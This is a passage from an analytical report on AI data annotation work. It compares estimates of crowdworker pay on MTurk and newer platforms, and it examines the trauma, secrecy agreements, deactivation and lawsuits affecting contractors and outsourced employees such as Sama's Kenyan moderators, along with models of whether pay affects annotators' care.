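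The ILO's averages also depend on who answered. The survey was a paid task, open to whoever took it first, and Berg expected it to attract people who wanted to voice an opinion. The ILO also sought more Indian workers on MTurk, so 52 per cent of the 489 respondents there lived in India, compared with about 18 per cent of the platform's workforce. Across the five platforms, workers in North America averaged $4.70 an hour, those in Asia and the Pacific $2.22 and those in Africa $1.33, so a different mix of countries would have produced a different overall average.

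### Why requesters seemed to pay so much more than workers earned

Hara and colleagues also used the same logs to calculate hourly pay by requester. The mean was $11.58, more than six times the median worker's wage.

Part of the gap arises because the requester figure leaves out returned tasks and tasks with no reward. Most of the rest arises because the $11.58 counts each requester once, however much work they offered. In the logs, 3,667 requesters had posted a single task, while one had posted 405,709.

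If nine researchers each posted one task at $12 an hour and a company posted 991 tasks of the same length at $2 an hour, the average requester would pay $11 an hour, but a worker who did all 1,000 tasks would earn about $2.09 an hour. The real data looked a lot like this. Of the 4,473 requesters who paid above the federal minimum wage, 3,511 had posted fewer than ten tasks. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour.

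The low-paid tasks were largely transcription. Half of the 313,559 tasks that matched the words "transcribe" and "data" paid less than $1.24 an hour. The 72,932 tasks that asked for an opinion or a classification, such as rating a picture or an article, paid a median of $8.94 an hour. Of the tasks in the logs, these are the most similar to harm ratings and preference comparisons.

MTurk workers probably earned more from judgments of that kind than the overall median suggests. The size of the difference is uncertain because Hara and colleagues sorted tasks by keywords in their descriptions and the $8.94 rate leaves out time spent between tasks. Because of that unpaid time, no one could count on earning $8.94 an hour for a full day.

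### The case that MTurk paid more

In *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) call the $2 wage an outlier and argue that critics have judged MTurk too harshly. They work for CloudResearch, which helps researchers run studies on MTurk and other sites. They had a commercial interest in MTurk's reputation, but also access to an unusually large database. From 26 million completed tasks, they calculated a mean wage of $5.48 an hour in the second half of 2015, rising to $6.85 by the end of 2019.

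Moss and colleagues also surveyed 2,026 American workers in December 2019, choosing people at random within four levels of experience. This improved on earlier surveys, which took whoever arrived first and so over-represented the most active workers, although only 11 per cent of the least experienced people invited took part. The median answer to how much people "can" earn on MTurk was $6.48 an hour, and the mean was $10.41. The researchers chose that wording because critics had called direct reports of earnings unreliable, but acknowledge that it may push the answers upward.

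The CloudResearch wages cover only the time between the start and end of completed tasks, so they exclude time spent on searching and returned work. A near equivalent in Hara and colleagues' data is the mean hourly rate per task, excluding tasks that paid nothing, which is $6.53. This is within the range Moss and colleagues found. Pay for completed tasks was therefore broadly similar in the two datasets, and the $2 wage is lower because it measures something different.

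| Source | Time counted | Type of average | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | completed and returned tasks | median worker | $1.77 |
| Hara and colleagues | as above, with overlaps merged and short gaps added | median worker | $1.99 |
| Hara and colleagues | paid tasks only | mean task | $6.53 |
| ILO survey, in Gizmodo | paid and unpaid time, as workers reported it | mean worker | $3.31 |
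| Moss and colleagues | completed tasks only | mean task | $5.48 to $6.85 |
| Moss and colleagues | left to the respondent | median estimate of what people "can" earn | $6.48 |

Moss and colleagues also object to medians. If a worker does nine tasks at $1 and one at $20, the median task pays $1 but the mean is $2.90, which better describes what the worker received. They are right about medians across tasks, but the $1.77 is a median across workers. Hara and colleagues calculated each worker's wage by dividing total rewards by total time, so it already includes high-paying tasks like the $20 one.

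Averaging the hourly rates of separate tasks can misstate a worker's hourly wage, because a task that takes seconds counts as much as one that takes an hour. Suppose a worker does one 10-cent task in ten seconds, or $36 an hour, and another in ten minutes, or 60 cents an hour. The mean rate is $18.30 an hour, but the worker has earned 20 cents in just over ten minutes, which is about $1.18 an hour.

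A better objection is that the median worker in the logs was close to a beginner, with about six hours on record and $11.90 in earnings. Experienced workers had scripts and other tools for catching good tasks, and they completed most of the work. Weighting by hours instead of by people accounts for this. Workers in Hara and colleagues' data earned an average of $95.96 over about 38.6 hours of merged working time, including short gaps. That is roughly $2.50 for the average hour worked, which is more than the median worker made but well below $6.

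Some of the remaining difference may be real. CloudResearch's customers mostly run academic studies, and surveys also paid better than transcription in Hara and colleagues' logs. Pay also seems to have risen after those logs ended. Moss and colleagues suggest that this was because researchers' norms had changed or requesters were competing harder for workers. For an American doing mainly academic surveys in 2019, $4 to $6 an hour after unpaid time seems plausible. A wage of $6.85 for completed tasks would be $5.14 if a quarter of the time was unpaid and $4.57 if a third was.

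The survey gives better evidence of what the money meant to people. About 56 per cent called MTurk paid leisure and 7.5 per cent a full-time job, while 20 per cent used the income for essential expenses. Most said they would rather stay on MTurk at their current earnings than take a retail or food-service job at typical pay. Half said another job would have to pay $20 an hour or more for them to switch. But 65 per cent also thought MTurk underpaid them, and people who found the pay intolerable had presumably left before the survey.

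### Why competition did not raise pay

MTurk had thousands of requesters, and a worker could leave one for another in seconds. In theory, this competition should have left anyone who underpaid without workers.

Economists call an employer's power to set pay below the competitive level monopsony. The word originally meant a market with only one employer, but Caldwell and Naidu (2020) explain that it now also covers markets with many. An employer has this power whenever most of its workers would stay after a pay cut. Economists usually measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to that employer, which is the percentage change in the work people offer divided by the percentage change in pay. Under perfect competition this elasticity would be infinite, because even a tiny pay cut would make every worker leave.

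*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated this elasticity on MTurk in two ways. The first used a large collection of task listings scraped from the site. Tasks often pay more because they are longer or harder, so simply comparing well-paid and badly paid tasks would have been misleading. The paper therefore used double machine learning, in which one model predicts a task's reward from its other features and a second predicts from the same features how readily workers take it up. The analysis then tests whether workers take up tasks faster than predicted when those tasks pay more than predicted.

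For the second estimate, Dube and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which pay was set at random, so it was unrelated to how hard the work was. In a summary of an earlier version, the Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes recruitment elasticity (whether pay attracts workers to a task) from retention elasticity (whether it keeps them working).

Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so a requester who raised pay by 10 per cent would attract only about 1 per cent more work. A requester getting 1,000 ratings at 10 cents each could cut the price to 5 cents and still get about 930, reducing total rewards from $100 to $47.

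A standard formula gives the price per label that would maximise a requester's profit. If a label is worth *v* to the requester and the elasticity is *e*, the best price is *v* × *e* ÷ (1 + *e*). The price is below *v* because a requester who raises pay to attract one more worker must also pay more to everyone who would have worked anyway. With an elasticity of 0.1, the best price is one-eleventh of the label's value, so the requester would pay 10 cents for a label worth $1.10. The formula shows how far requesters could have pushed pay down, but they may have paid more, for instance if they were in a hurry or thought 10 cents was unfair.

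Workers may have responded so weakly because they could infer little about hourly pay from a task's reward. In Hara and colleagues' logs, the reward accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in hourly pay between groups of tasks, and workers had no easy way to tell a quick 5-cent task from a slow one before starting. Trying a different requester could therefore mean more unpaid time.

Workers also had too little work. VoxEU reports that 88 per cent of those in the ILO's 2017 survey wanted more, by an average of 12 hours a week. People that short of tasks are unlikely to turn many down. A surplus of workers would have held pay down even if no requester had power over them, so monopsony is probably only part of the explanation.

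### What newer projects pay

Contractor platforms often advertise hourly rates that few MTurk workers earned. Scale AI, for example, allegedly promised Outlier workers $25 to $40 an hour. Advertised rates are a poor guide to the effective wage because they cover only the time the platform agrees to pay for. There is no known public record of working time comparable to the MTurk logs for Outlier, Mercor or DataAnnotation, which Surge AI runs.

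The most useful American evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The two groups surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 over a full year.

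Contractors' median rate was $20.50 an hour, close to the $21 for full-time employees and well above the $14.60 for part-time employees. At least among these respondents, low hourly rates and contractor status are separate problems.

Unpaid time reduces the contractors' pay advantage. Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said their employer paid them for time when no tasks were available. Just over half received no pay for qualifying tests. Fifty-six per cent of contractors had unpaid training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees.

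A contractor who earns $20.50 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay would have an effective wage of $16.07 an hour, or $13.80 after self-employment tax. An employee paid about $15 for every hour, including waiting time, would keep the same amount after payroll tax. On these assumptions, a contractor with a posted rate 40 per cent above the part-time employees' median would end up only slightly ahead of them.

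The survey's sample is small and probably not typical. The organisers piloted the questions with union members and recruited through social media and workers' networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the findings would "support the efforts of worker organizations". People with complaints had more reason to answer than those without.

The contractors' median is based on 21 reported wages, after the researchers removed two much higher ones. A few more replies from well-paid specialists could have changed it considerably. The report puts contractors at 19 per cent of the sample in one place and 23 per cent in another. Workers from Scale AI, Mercor and DataAnnotation took part, but the researchers published medians by employment status, not by company. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective wage, and about 16 of those believed it had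 fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

### Applying the MTurk findings to better-paid work

The formula applies to hourly projects as well as piece rates, because a limit on paid time per task can turn an hourly rate into a piece rate. A rater at the outsourcing firm Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a video might take ten minutes to check but earn only five minutes' pay. At $15 an hour, the rater would get a fixed $1.25 per video, so a ten-minute check would pay an effective wage of $7.50 an hour.

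MTurk workers' unpaid time came in seconds and minutes, spent searching for tasks and returning them. On newer projects it tends to come in longer stretches, such as a training course, a test for a project that never offers any work, or an afternoon with an empty queue. The MTurk estimates of a quarter to a third therefore do not necessarily apply to Outlier or Mercor, where the unpaid share could be higher or lower and probably varies a lot between projects.

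MTurk's low rejection rate is a particularly poor guide to how much pay workers lose on long tasks. A worker who had one 10-cent rating in 200 rejected lost very little. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker ran over. The worker also described red-team projects that gave annotators two hours to get the model to misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. Someone on $30 an hour who succeeded in two slots out of three would average $20 an hour. Their earnings would fall as the model became harder to break, which makes this an awkward way to pay for safety testing.

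MTurk's wage levels do not carry over to work paid at $20.50 an hour. If a third of working time is unpaid, that rate becomes $13.67, which is nearly twice the federal minimum wage but slightly below the $13.75 that Missouri required in mid-2025. The contrast between a generous average requester and low worker earnings also largely disappears where one platform sets the rates. The main gap is then between the advertised rate and what workers earn per hour when unpaid time is counted.

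Dube and colleagues estimated their elasticity of 0.1 in an open marketplace of tiny tasks, and there is no good reason to expect the same number for specialists who can earn $50 an hour elsewhere. Generalists may have less choice. Joining a new platform can mean more unpaid tests, and one worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that non-disclosure agreements had weakened their CV because they could not describe their work.

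## Disturbing material and job insecurity, for contractors and for employees

An hourly wage, even one that counts unpaid time, does not reflect several harms of annotation work. Some annotators read accounts of child abuse for most of the day. Contractors can lose an account overnight, and many annotators sign agreements that bar them from discussing their work. Contractor status affects who pays for these harms, but it is less clear that it causes them, because employees of outsourcing firms do some of the most disturbing work.

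### What the material does to people

To teach a model to recognise descriptions of sexual abuse, a developer needs people to read and label such descriptions. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of how task designers warn crowd workers about harmful content, notes that people increasingly get the sensitive tasks as software takes over the routine ones. Red teaming adds a further strain. Social media moderators review what other people have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that a red-teamer has to invent the harmful conversation and play a part in it, then write up the result and start again.

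Since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has recognised that repeated or extreme exposure to details of traumatic events as part of a job can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even if the exposure is through a screen. Most of the research is on content moderators rather than annotators, but the jobs overlap because moderators' decisions can also be used to train automated filters.

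*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 166 moderators recruited through a large technology company's contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines filled in standard questionnaires. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About 26 per cent scored above the threshold for probable PTSD, and 48.5 per cent scored above the threshold for probable depression.

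The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but clinical interviews, a stricter test, found the disorder in only one moderator. Surveys that rely on questionnaires may therefore greatly overstate how many moderators have PTSD. The interviewers still rated the moderators' symptoms as much more severe than the other group's, by about one and a half standard deviations. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, although a ratio from so few people is very imprecise.

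More than half of each Seattle group earned over $90,000 a year, so low pay is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The comparison group included only people who did not expect to see disturbing material, so the study doesn't show that annotation is safe. Someone who rates toxic text for a chatbot has more in common with the moderators than with that group.

The highest distress scores come from Africa. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators, most of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok through outsourcing firms, and interviewed 15 of them. Their average score on the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress, was 21.9, compared with 9.9 in the general population. Fifty-five per cent of the moderators scored above 20, which indicates at least moderate-to-severe distress. *Content Moderator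 Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) found an average of 10.7 among 160 moderators on other continents.

Some of that gap may come from recruitment. Abdelkadir and colleagues distributed their survey through moderators' online groups, and 62 per cent of respondents had left the work. Spence and DeMarco recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators. Online groups are more likely than a company's pool to include people who are angry about a former job.

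Within the African sample, distress rose by about 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale of how often people saw harmful content. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about five points, so frequency of exposure probably explains only part of the 11-point gap with other regions. Former moderators who had found another job scored about four points lower for distress than those without one. Unemployment may have added to distress, but severe distress may also have made it harder to find work.

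*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) cites Kenyan court records in which Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with conditions including severe PTSD, anxiety and depression. Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause. A doctor's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but these moderators were seeking compensation and there was no comparison group. The diagnoses also cannot show how common such harm is among moderators generally.

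### Who pays when an annotator falls ill

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect their employees from recognised hazards that could cause death or serious physical harm. A platform has no such general duty to its independent contractors, so the Act does not require it to assess how a month of red teaming might affect them. The duty's focus on physical harm also limits its benefit to employees who work with disturbing material.

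An employee who falls ill because of work can claim workers' compensation to cover treatment, but a contractor cannot. California covers psychiatric injuries if work was the main cause, although employees usually need at least six months in the job first. That condition would exclude many people on short annotation projects, even if the law counted them as employees. Contractors can sue the company for negligence, which employees covered by workers' compensation generally cannot do. But a lawsuit is slow and may fail, and the contractor has to pay for therapy in the meantime.

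Outlier workers sued Scale AI in January 2025. According to TechCrunch, they alleged that Scale had them write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without adequate psychological support. They also alleged that Scale misled them about the work when it recruited them and retaliated against people who sought counselling. The plaintiffs said they had developed PTSD, depression and anxiety, and asked for damages and a medical monitoring programme. Scale replied that it gives advance notice of sensitive content, lets contributors opt out at any time and offers health and wellness programmes.

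Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, makes a similar but more general claim that some annotators who approached it had seen deeply disturbing content "with no support or recourse". The firm has an obvious interest in that account. If Scale's description is accurate, its contributors have a freedom to skip tasks that many employed moderators lack. Abdelkadir and colleagues, drawing on earlier accounts from African moderators, report that these moderators had to decide on every item and could not skip the most graphic ones. But a contractor who skips a task may lose the pay for it, so the option is most useful to people who can afford the loss.

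Employment does not guarantee good health cover either. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed American data workers, including both employees and contractors, and found that only 23 per cent had health insurance from an employer. According to Odongo, the Kenyan moderators' cover was around 50,000 shillings (roughly $390) each.

### Secrecy agreements

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models and users' data confidential, but the agreements that annotators and moderators sign often go much further. Abdelkadir and colleagues heard about agreements that prohibited moderators from naming the client, revealing where the office was or describing the kind of content they reviewed.

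This makes it harder to get help. Odongo reports that many Kenyan moderators felt unable to tell outside therapists what had caused their symptoms. Low pay also made outside therapy harder to get, which left moderators with the counsellors provided by the outsourcing firms. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that what they said in those sessions reached their managers. One moderator calculated that two counsellors could see at most 42 people a day, on a shift of more than 200.

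In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had discussed their work with fewer people had more severe depression and, among those who had experienced trauma, more severe PTSD symptoms. Secrecy may have done harm, or moderators who felt worse may have talked less. A survey taken at a single time cannot show which explanation is right.

Both contractors and employees sign these agreements, so contractor status does not explain why they exist, but it does affect what American workers can do about them. Federal labour law gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss their pay and conditions with one another, and an employer cannot remove that right with a secrecy clause. Independent contractors do not have this right under that law. An employed rater who told colleagues that a task had caused nightmares would have some legal protection against dismissal, whereas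 a contractor who did the same could lose the account.

### Losing access to work

Deactivation ends a contractor's income immediately, sometimes without explanation. On MTurk, deactivated workers also lost their approval rating and qualifications, which could have taken years to build up and had no value on other platforms. Kauffman writes that Turkopticon organisers met Amazon's MTurk staff to pass on complaints and propose solutions, but workers had no formal way to make Amazon act on them. Clarkson's clients similarly allege that, on newer platforms, they could not challenge an automated system that controlled their work and income.

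American employees dismissed through no fault of their own can usually claim unemployment insurance, but deactivated contractors usually cannot, and they may not know whether they were at fault. The risk of deactivation probably also discourages contractors who still have accounts from complaining about disturbing projects, since they could lose all their work without ever learning why. There are no good measurements of how often platforms deactivate annotators or how long those annotators go without income.

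Employees can also lose income without losing their job, much as contractors do when their task queue is empty. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes a former moderator at an American-based outsourcing firm in Nairobi who spent months at a time "on the bench", without stable income and unsure when work would resume.

The difference between contractors and employees is clearer when an operation closes. Amazon gave MTurk workers 34 days' notice by email and no severance. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama issued redundancy notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires a month's notice and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed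 year of service. An employee with four years at Sama would be entitled to 60 days' severance pay, while someone with ten years on MTurk was entitled only to the money they had already earned.

### Exposure of personal data

Annotators give platforms a lot of personal information before they earn anything. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks of a data breach at a third party. The exposed information allegedly included recordings of job interviews, screenshots of workers' computers and facial biometric data, which workers can't easily change as they could a leaked password.

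One of the suits alleges that Mercor also broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Plaintiffs say the company monitored contractors' computers, passed the data to clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

Employers monitor their staff too. GIZ describes management software that tracks data workers' keystrokes and errors in real time. Contractor status matters mainly because contractors often work on their own computers, where a screenshot can capture a bank statement or a message from a relative. Contractors also have no guaranteed wage when a client pauses work, as Meta did with Mercor while it investigated the breach, even though the breach was not their fault.

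### Sama's employees in Nairobi

The best-known employed annotators, the Sama workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, also suffered these harms, which suggests that contractor status is not the main cause.

The fullest account of the project is Perrigo's (2023) TIME article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers read passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and labelled them by type. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that could detect such material in ChatGPT's answers and in training data for future models.

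The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, payable to Sama. Most annotators earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and more senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also had to cover other costs, including managers and buildings.

Workers told TIME they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which would leave two to four minutes for each. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long. Sama offered counselling, but all four workers said the sessions did not help and were rare because of pressure to meet targets. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama said staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time.

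The work ended in early 2022, eight months early. In a separate pilot project, Sama had begun to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal under American law. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories only after the pilot began, and it ended all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had never intended to collect illegal material and blamed a miscommunication. Ending the contract spared the annotators further exposure, but most moved to other Sama projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for handling explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

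In May 2023, more than 150 workers on contracts for Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and OpenAI formed Africa's first content moderators' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a timeline of the moderators' lawsuit. Two former OpenAI annotators, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, became prominent organisers and later helped write *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study of the industry by researchers and moderators.

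### The Kenyan lawsuits

The main Kenyan lawsuits concern Sama's work for Meta, not the OpenAI project. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions. In 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and closed its moderation centre in Nairobi. In a second case that year, 185 moderators alleged unfair dismissal and claimed that Majorel, which took over the Meta contract, had told its recruiters to avoid people from Sama.

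In 2023 a Kenyan labour court rejected Meta's argument that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was not based there and did not employ the moderators. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that mediation collapsed that October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. The cases could then have moved towards trial, but in February 2026 the labour court postponed another ruling. By November, more than four years after Motaung sued, it was still undecided who owed the moderators anything. That month, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group concerned with accountability in Africa's technology sector, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

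*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a newer case that is closer to annotation, a suit by 30 former Sama employees who labelled images, audio and video to train Meta's AI, including recordings from its smart glasses. One alleges that only sexual material appeared on the screen on the first day, that this was not in the job description, and that Sama responded to a protest by presenting a secrecy agreement to sign. The workers also claim that, after details of the project reached the press, Sama made them redundant to frustrate their complaints. They want the court to declare the secrecy agreement void and award each of them 100 million shillings, or roughly $775,000.

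Employees may get little recovery time, according to work schedules filed in the case. One schedule shows a seven-hour day with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing. By mid-January 2026, working time had risen to eight hours and 26 minutes, and break time had fallen to 30 minutes. The documents come from the workers' side, and the court has yet to rule on the workers' claims. Sama did not answer The Standard's questions about the allegations. In the older case, Meta, Sama and Majorel deny wrongdoing and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

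### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Employment may offer little protection even without the very low wages and slow courts of the Sama case. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, provides an American example. Its raters assess answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and Google's AI search summaries. Google says they are employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not of Google.

Bansal (2025) reported in the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* that general raters started at $16 an hour and "super raters", who have specialist knowledge, at $21. This is at least ten times what most of Sama's OpenAI annotators took home, though modest for people with advanced degrees. One rater at first had 30 minutes for each task, but soon had 15 to read, check and rate around 500 words. Another, hired as a writing analyst, found that the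 work included violent and sexual material, which neither the job title nor the description had mentioned. The Outlier plaintiffs and the Kenyan moderators make almost the same complaint about recruitment.

In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters without warning in at least two rounds. Workers had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union over pay and job security, and some believed the company was retaliating. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but GlobalLogic was also cutting jobs more widely, and the layoffs alone are not enough to establish a motive.

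WIRED also found that super raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through its subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same job. Each extra company between the worker and Google may take a share of what Google pays, whatever the worker's legal status.

### What employment changed

Employees at Sama and GlobalLogic still faced low pay, disturbing work and sudden layoffs, so making every contractor an employee would not be enough to remove these harms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), whose reporters spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, similarly describes outsourcing as an arm's-length arrangement that makes abuse easier and accountability harder. The client can set the targets and the price while another company is responsible for the workers' health.

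In some ways employment made workers more dependent on their employers. Many African moderators had moved to another country for the job, and Abdelkadir and colleagues heard from several whose employers had let their work permits expire. These moderators were afraid of the police and could not visit their families. An Outlier contractor working at home has no comparable reason to stay in a job that is making them ill.

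Employees did have more legal options. The Kenyan moderators could bring claims for unfair dismissal without first proving that Sama employed them, though they still had to argue that Meta was responsible too. American contractors usually have to prove that they were misclassified before a court will consider their claims for unpaid wages. GlobalLogic's raters could complain to the labour board, which cannot protect independent contractors. In June 2026, a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers could join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

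Workers can win compensation by using these rights. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators with long-term mental health problems, according to Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*. Those moderators worked for outside vendors, so a client can have to pay for harm to people it does not employ. But one former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that employers had blacklisted people who sued.

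None of these cases is a controlled comparison. Sama's annotators differed from Outlier's contractors in country, wages, hours, client and the material they read, as well as in legal status. Outsourcing firms may also receive more of the worst material because clients want it handled in a supervised office, which would make employment look more harmful than it is. Journalists and lawyers hear mostly from employees and contractors who have complaints.

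A better test would be to measure annotators' health and income before and after their company moves them from contracts to its payroll, while they keep doing the same tasks. Scale made this change with Chloe Agape in New York, who alleges in a lawsuit that some hours remained unpaid afterwards. One person's case cannot settle the question, and no known study has followed a larger group through such a change.

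## Whether pay and conditions change how carefully annotators work

Low wages, unpaid hours and sudden deactivation are bad for annotators, and could also be bad for AI safety if they lead annotators to take less care over each label. Higher pay does not necessarily make annotators more careful, because a worker on a piece rate gains from hurrying whether the rate is high or low.

### Why a higher piece rate may not buy care

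Suppose an annotator spends *t* seconds on each task and *s* seconds finding the next one. The requester pays *r* for every accepted task, and the chance of acceptance, *a*(*t*), rises with the time the annotator spends. Average earnings per second are then:

*r* × *a*(*t*) ÷ (*t* + *s*)

An annotator who wants to earn as much as possible will choose the *t* that makes this figure largest. Doubling the piece rate *r* doubles earnings at every value of *t*, so the best *t* stays the same. Earnings peak where *a*′(*t*) ÷ *a*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (*t* + *s*), an equation that does not include *r*. At that point, one more second raises the chance of acceptance by the same proportion as it lengthens the whole cycle of searching and working.

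Suppose a harm rating pays 10 cents and takes 10 seconds to find. Requesters accept 90 per cent of careless answers, which take another 20 seconds each, and 99 per cent of careful ones, which take another 60. A careless worker completes 120 ratings an hour and earns $10.80 for the 108 that are accepted, while a careful worker completes about 51 and earns about $5.09. If the requester doubles the price to 20 cents, they earn $21.60 and $10.18, so the careless worker still earns about twice as much.

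To make careful work pay better than careless work, a requester has to reject more of the careless answers. In this example, the requester would have to accept fewer than about 42 per cent of them. MTurk requesters rejected only 0.6 per cent of tasks in the logs that Hara and colleagues studied, far too few to meet that threshold.

In this model, a shortage of tasks makes workers more careful. If finding a task took more than 380 seconds instead of 10, the careful worker would earn more than the faster one, because losing a scarce task would reduce earnings by more than the 40 seconds saved would add. Time limits make workers less careful, because nobody can give the careful answer, which takes 60 seconds, if the task expires after 45.

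Hourly pay removes the reward for hurrying, since a worker earns the same hourly wage whether a label takes 20 seconds or 60. It does not reward care either, and a worker could idle. Employers often respond with quotas, which bring back the pressure to hurry. Sama's annotators, for example, had targets to meet on each shift.

Real annotators are also more scrupulous than the model assumes. *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a survey of crowdsourcing research, describes a test in which 175 MTurk workers rolled a die in private and received 25 cents for each point they reported. The reports averaged 3.91, close to the 3.5 expected from honest reporting and well below the 6 that would have resulted if everyone had claimed the maximum. Most of these workers passed up money they could have taken without being caught. But hurrying is easier to excuse than lying, especially when nobody has told the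 worker how much care is enough.

### When higher pay does buy care

The piece rate doesn't affect the annotator's choice between care and speed, because any time saved can be spent on another task at the same rate. A raise increases the value of an accepted task and the value of the saved time by the same proportion.

That is no longer true if each worker can do the task only once. Suppose the annotator can earn $6 an hour elsewhere. Forty extra seconds of care then cost 6.7 cents in lost earnings and raise the chance of payment by nine percentage points. On a 10-cent task, that increase is worth only 0.9 cents, so the annotator loses money by taking more care. On a $1 task it is worth 9 cents, so the annotator comes out ahead. The annotator breaks even at about 74 cents, more than seven times the original price.

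Higher pay can also buy care if careless workers risk losing a source of income that they value. Economists call pay set above the going rate for such reasons an efficiency wage, and Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz gave the best-known version of this argument in 1984. Let *w* be the hourly earnings from careful work and *w*₀ what the annotator could earn elsewhere. The annotator expects another *T* hours of work from this source, and each careless hour carries a probability *p* of losing it. If carelessness brings in an extra *g* an hour, careful work pays better when:

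*p* × *T* × (*w* − *w*₀) > *g*

In the harm rating example, suppose the annotator expects 500 more hours of work, could earn $5 an hour elsewhere, and runs a 1 per cent risk of deactivation for each careless hour. At 10 cents a rating, careful work earns only 9 cents an hour more than the alternative. Losing the 500 hours would cost the annotator about $46, so the expected loss from a careless hour is 46 cents, far less than the $5.71 gained by hurrying. At 20 cents a rating, losing the 500 hours would cost about $2,590. The expected loss from a careless hour is then $25.90, more than the $11.42 gained by hurrying, so the annotator is better off working carefully.

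The argument depends on more than the wage. If every platform doubled its pay, *w*₀ would rise too, and deactivation would hurt workers only because finding new work takes time. If a project may end next week, *T* is small. And if a platform mistakenly deactivates careful people almost as often as it deactivates careless ones, care offers little protection and *p* is small, since *p* should count only the extra risk from carelessness.

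MTurk workers had approval ratings to protect. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave MTurk workers questions from an IQ test and found that they performed better when wrong answers could damage their reputation. Results were worse when pay was very low or very high.

A promise of future work may be too vague to have the same effect. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating MTurk workers, including a promise of later jobs. The two that stood out for quality both tied a worker's pay to the answers of other workers.

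### Experiments that raised pay

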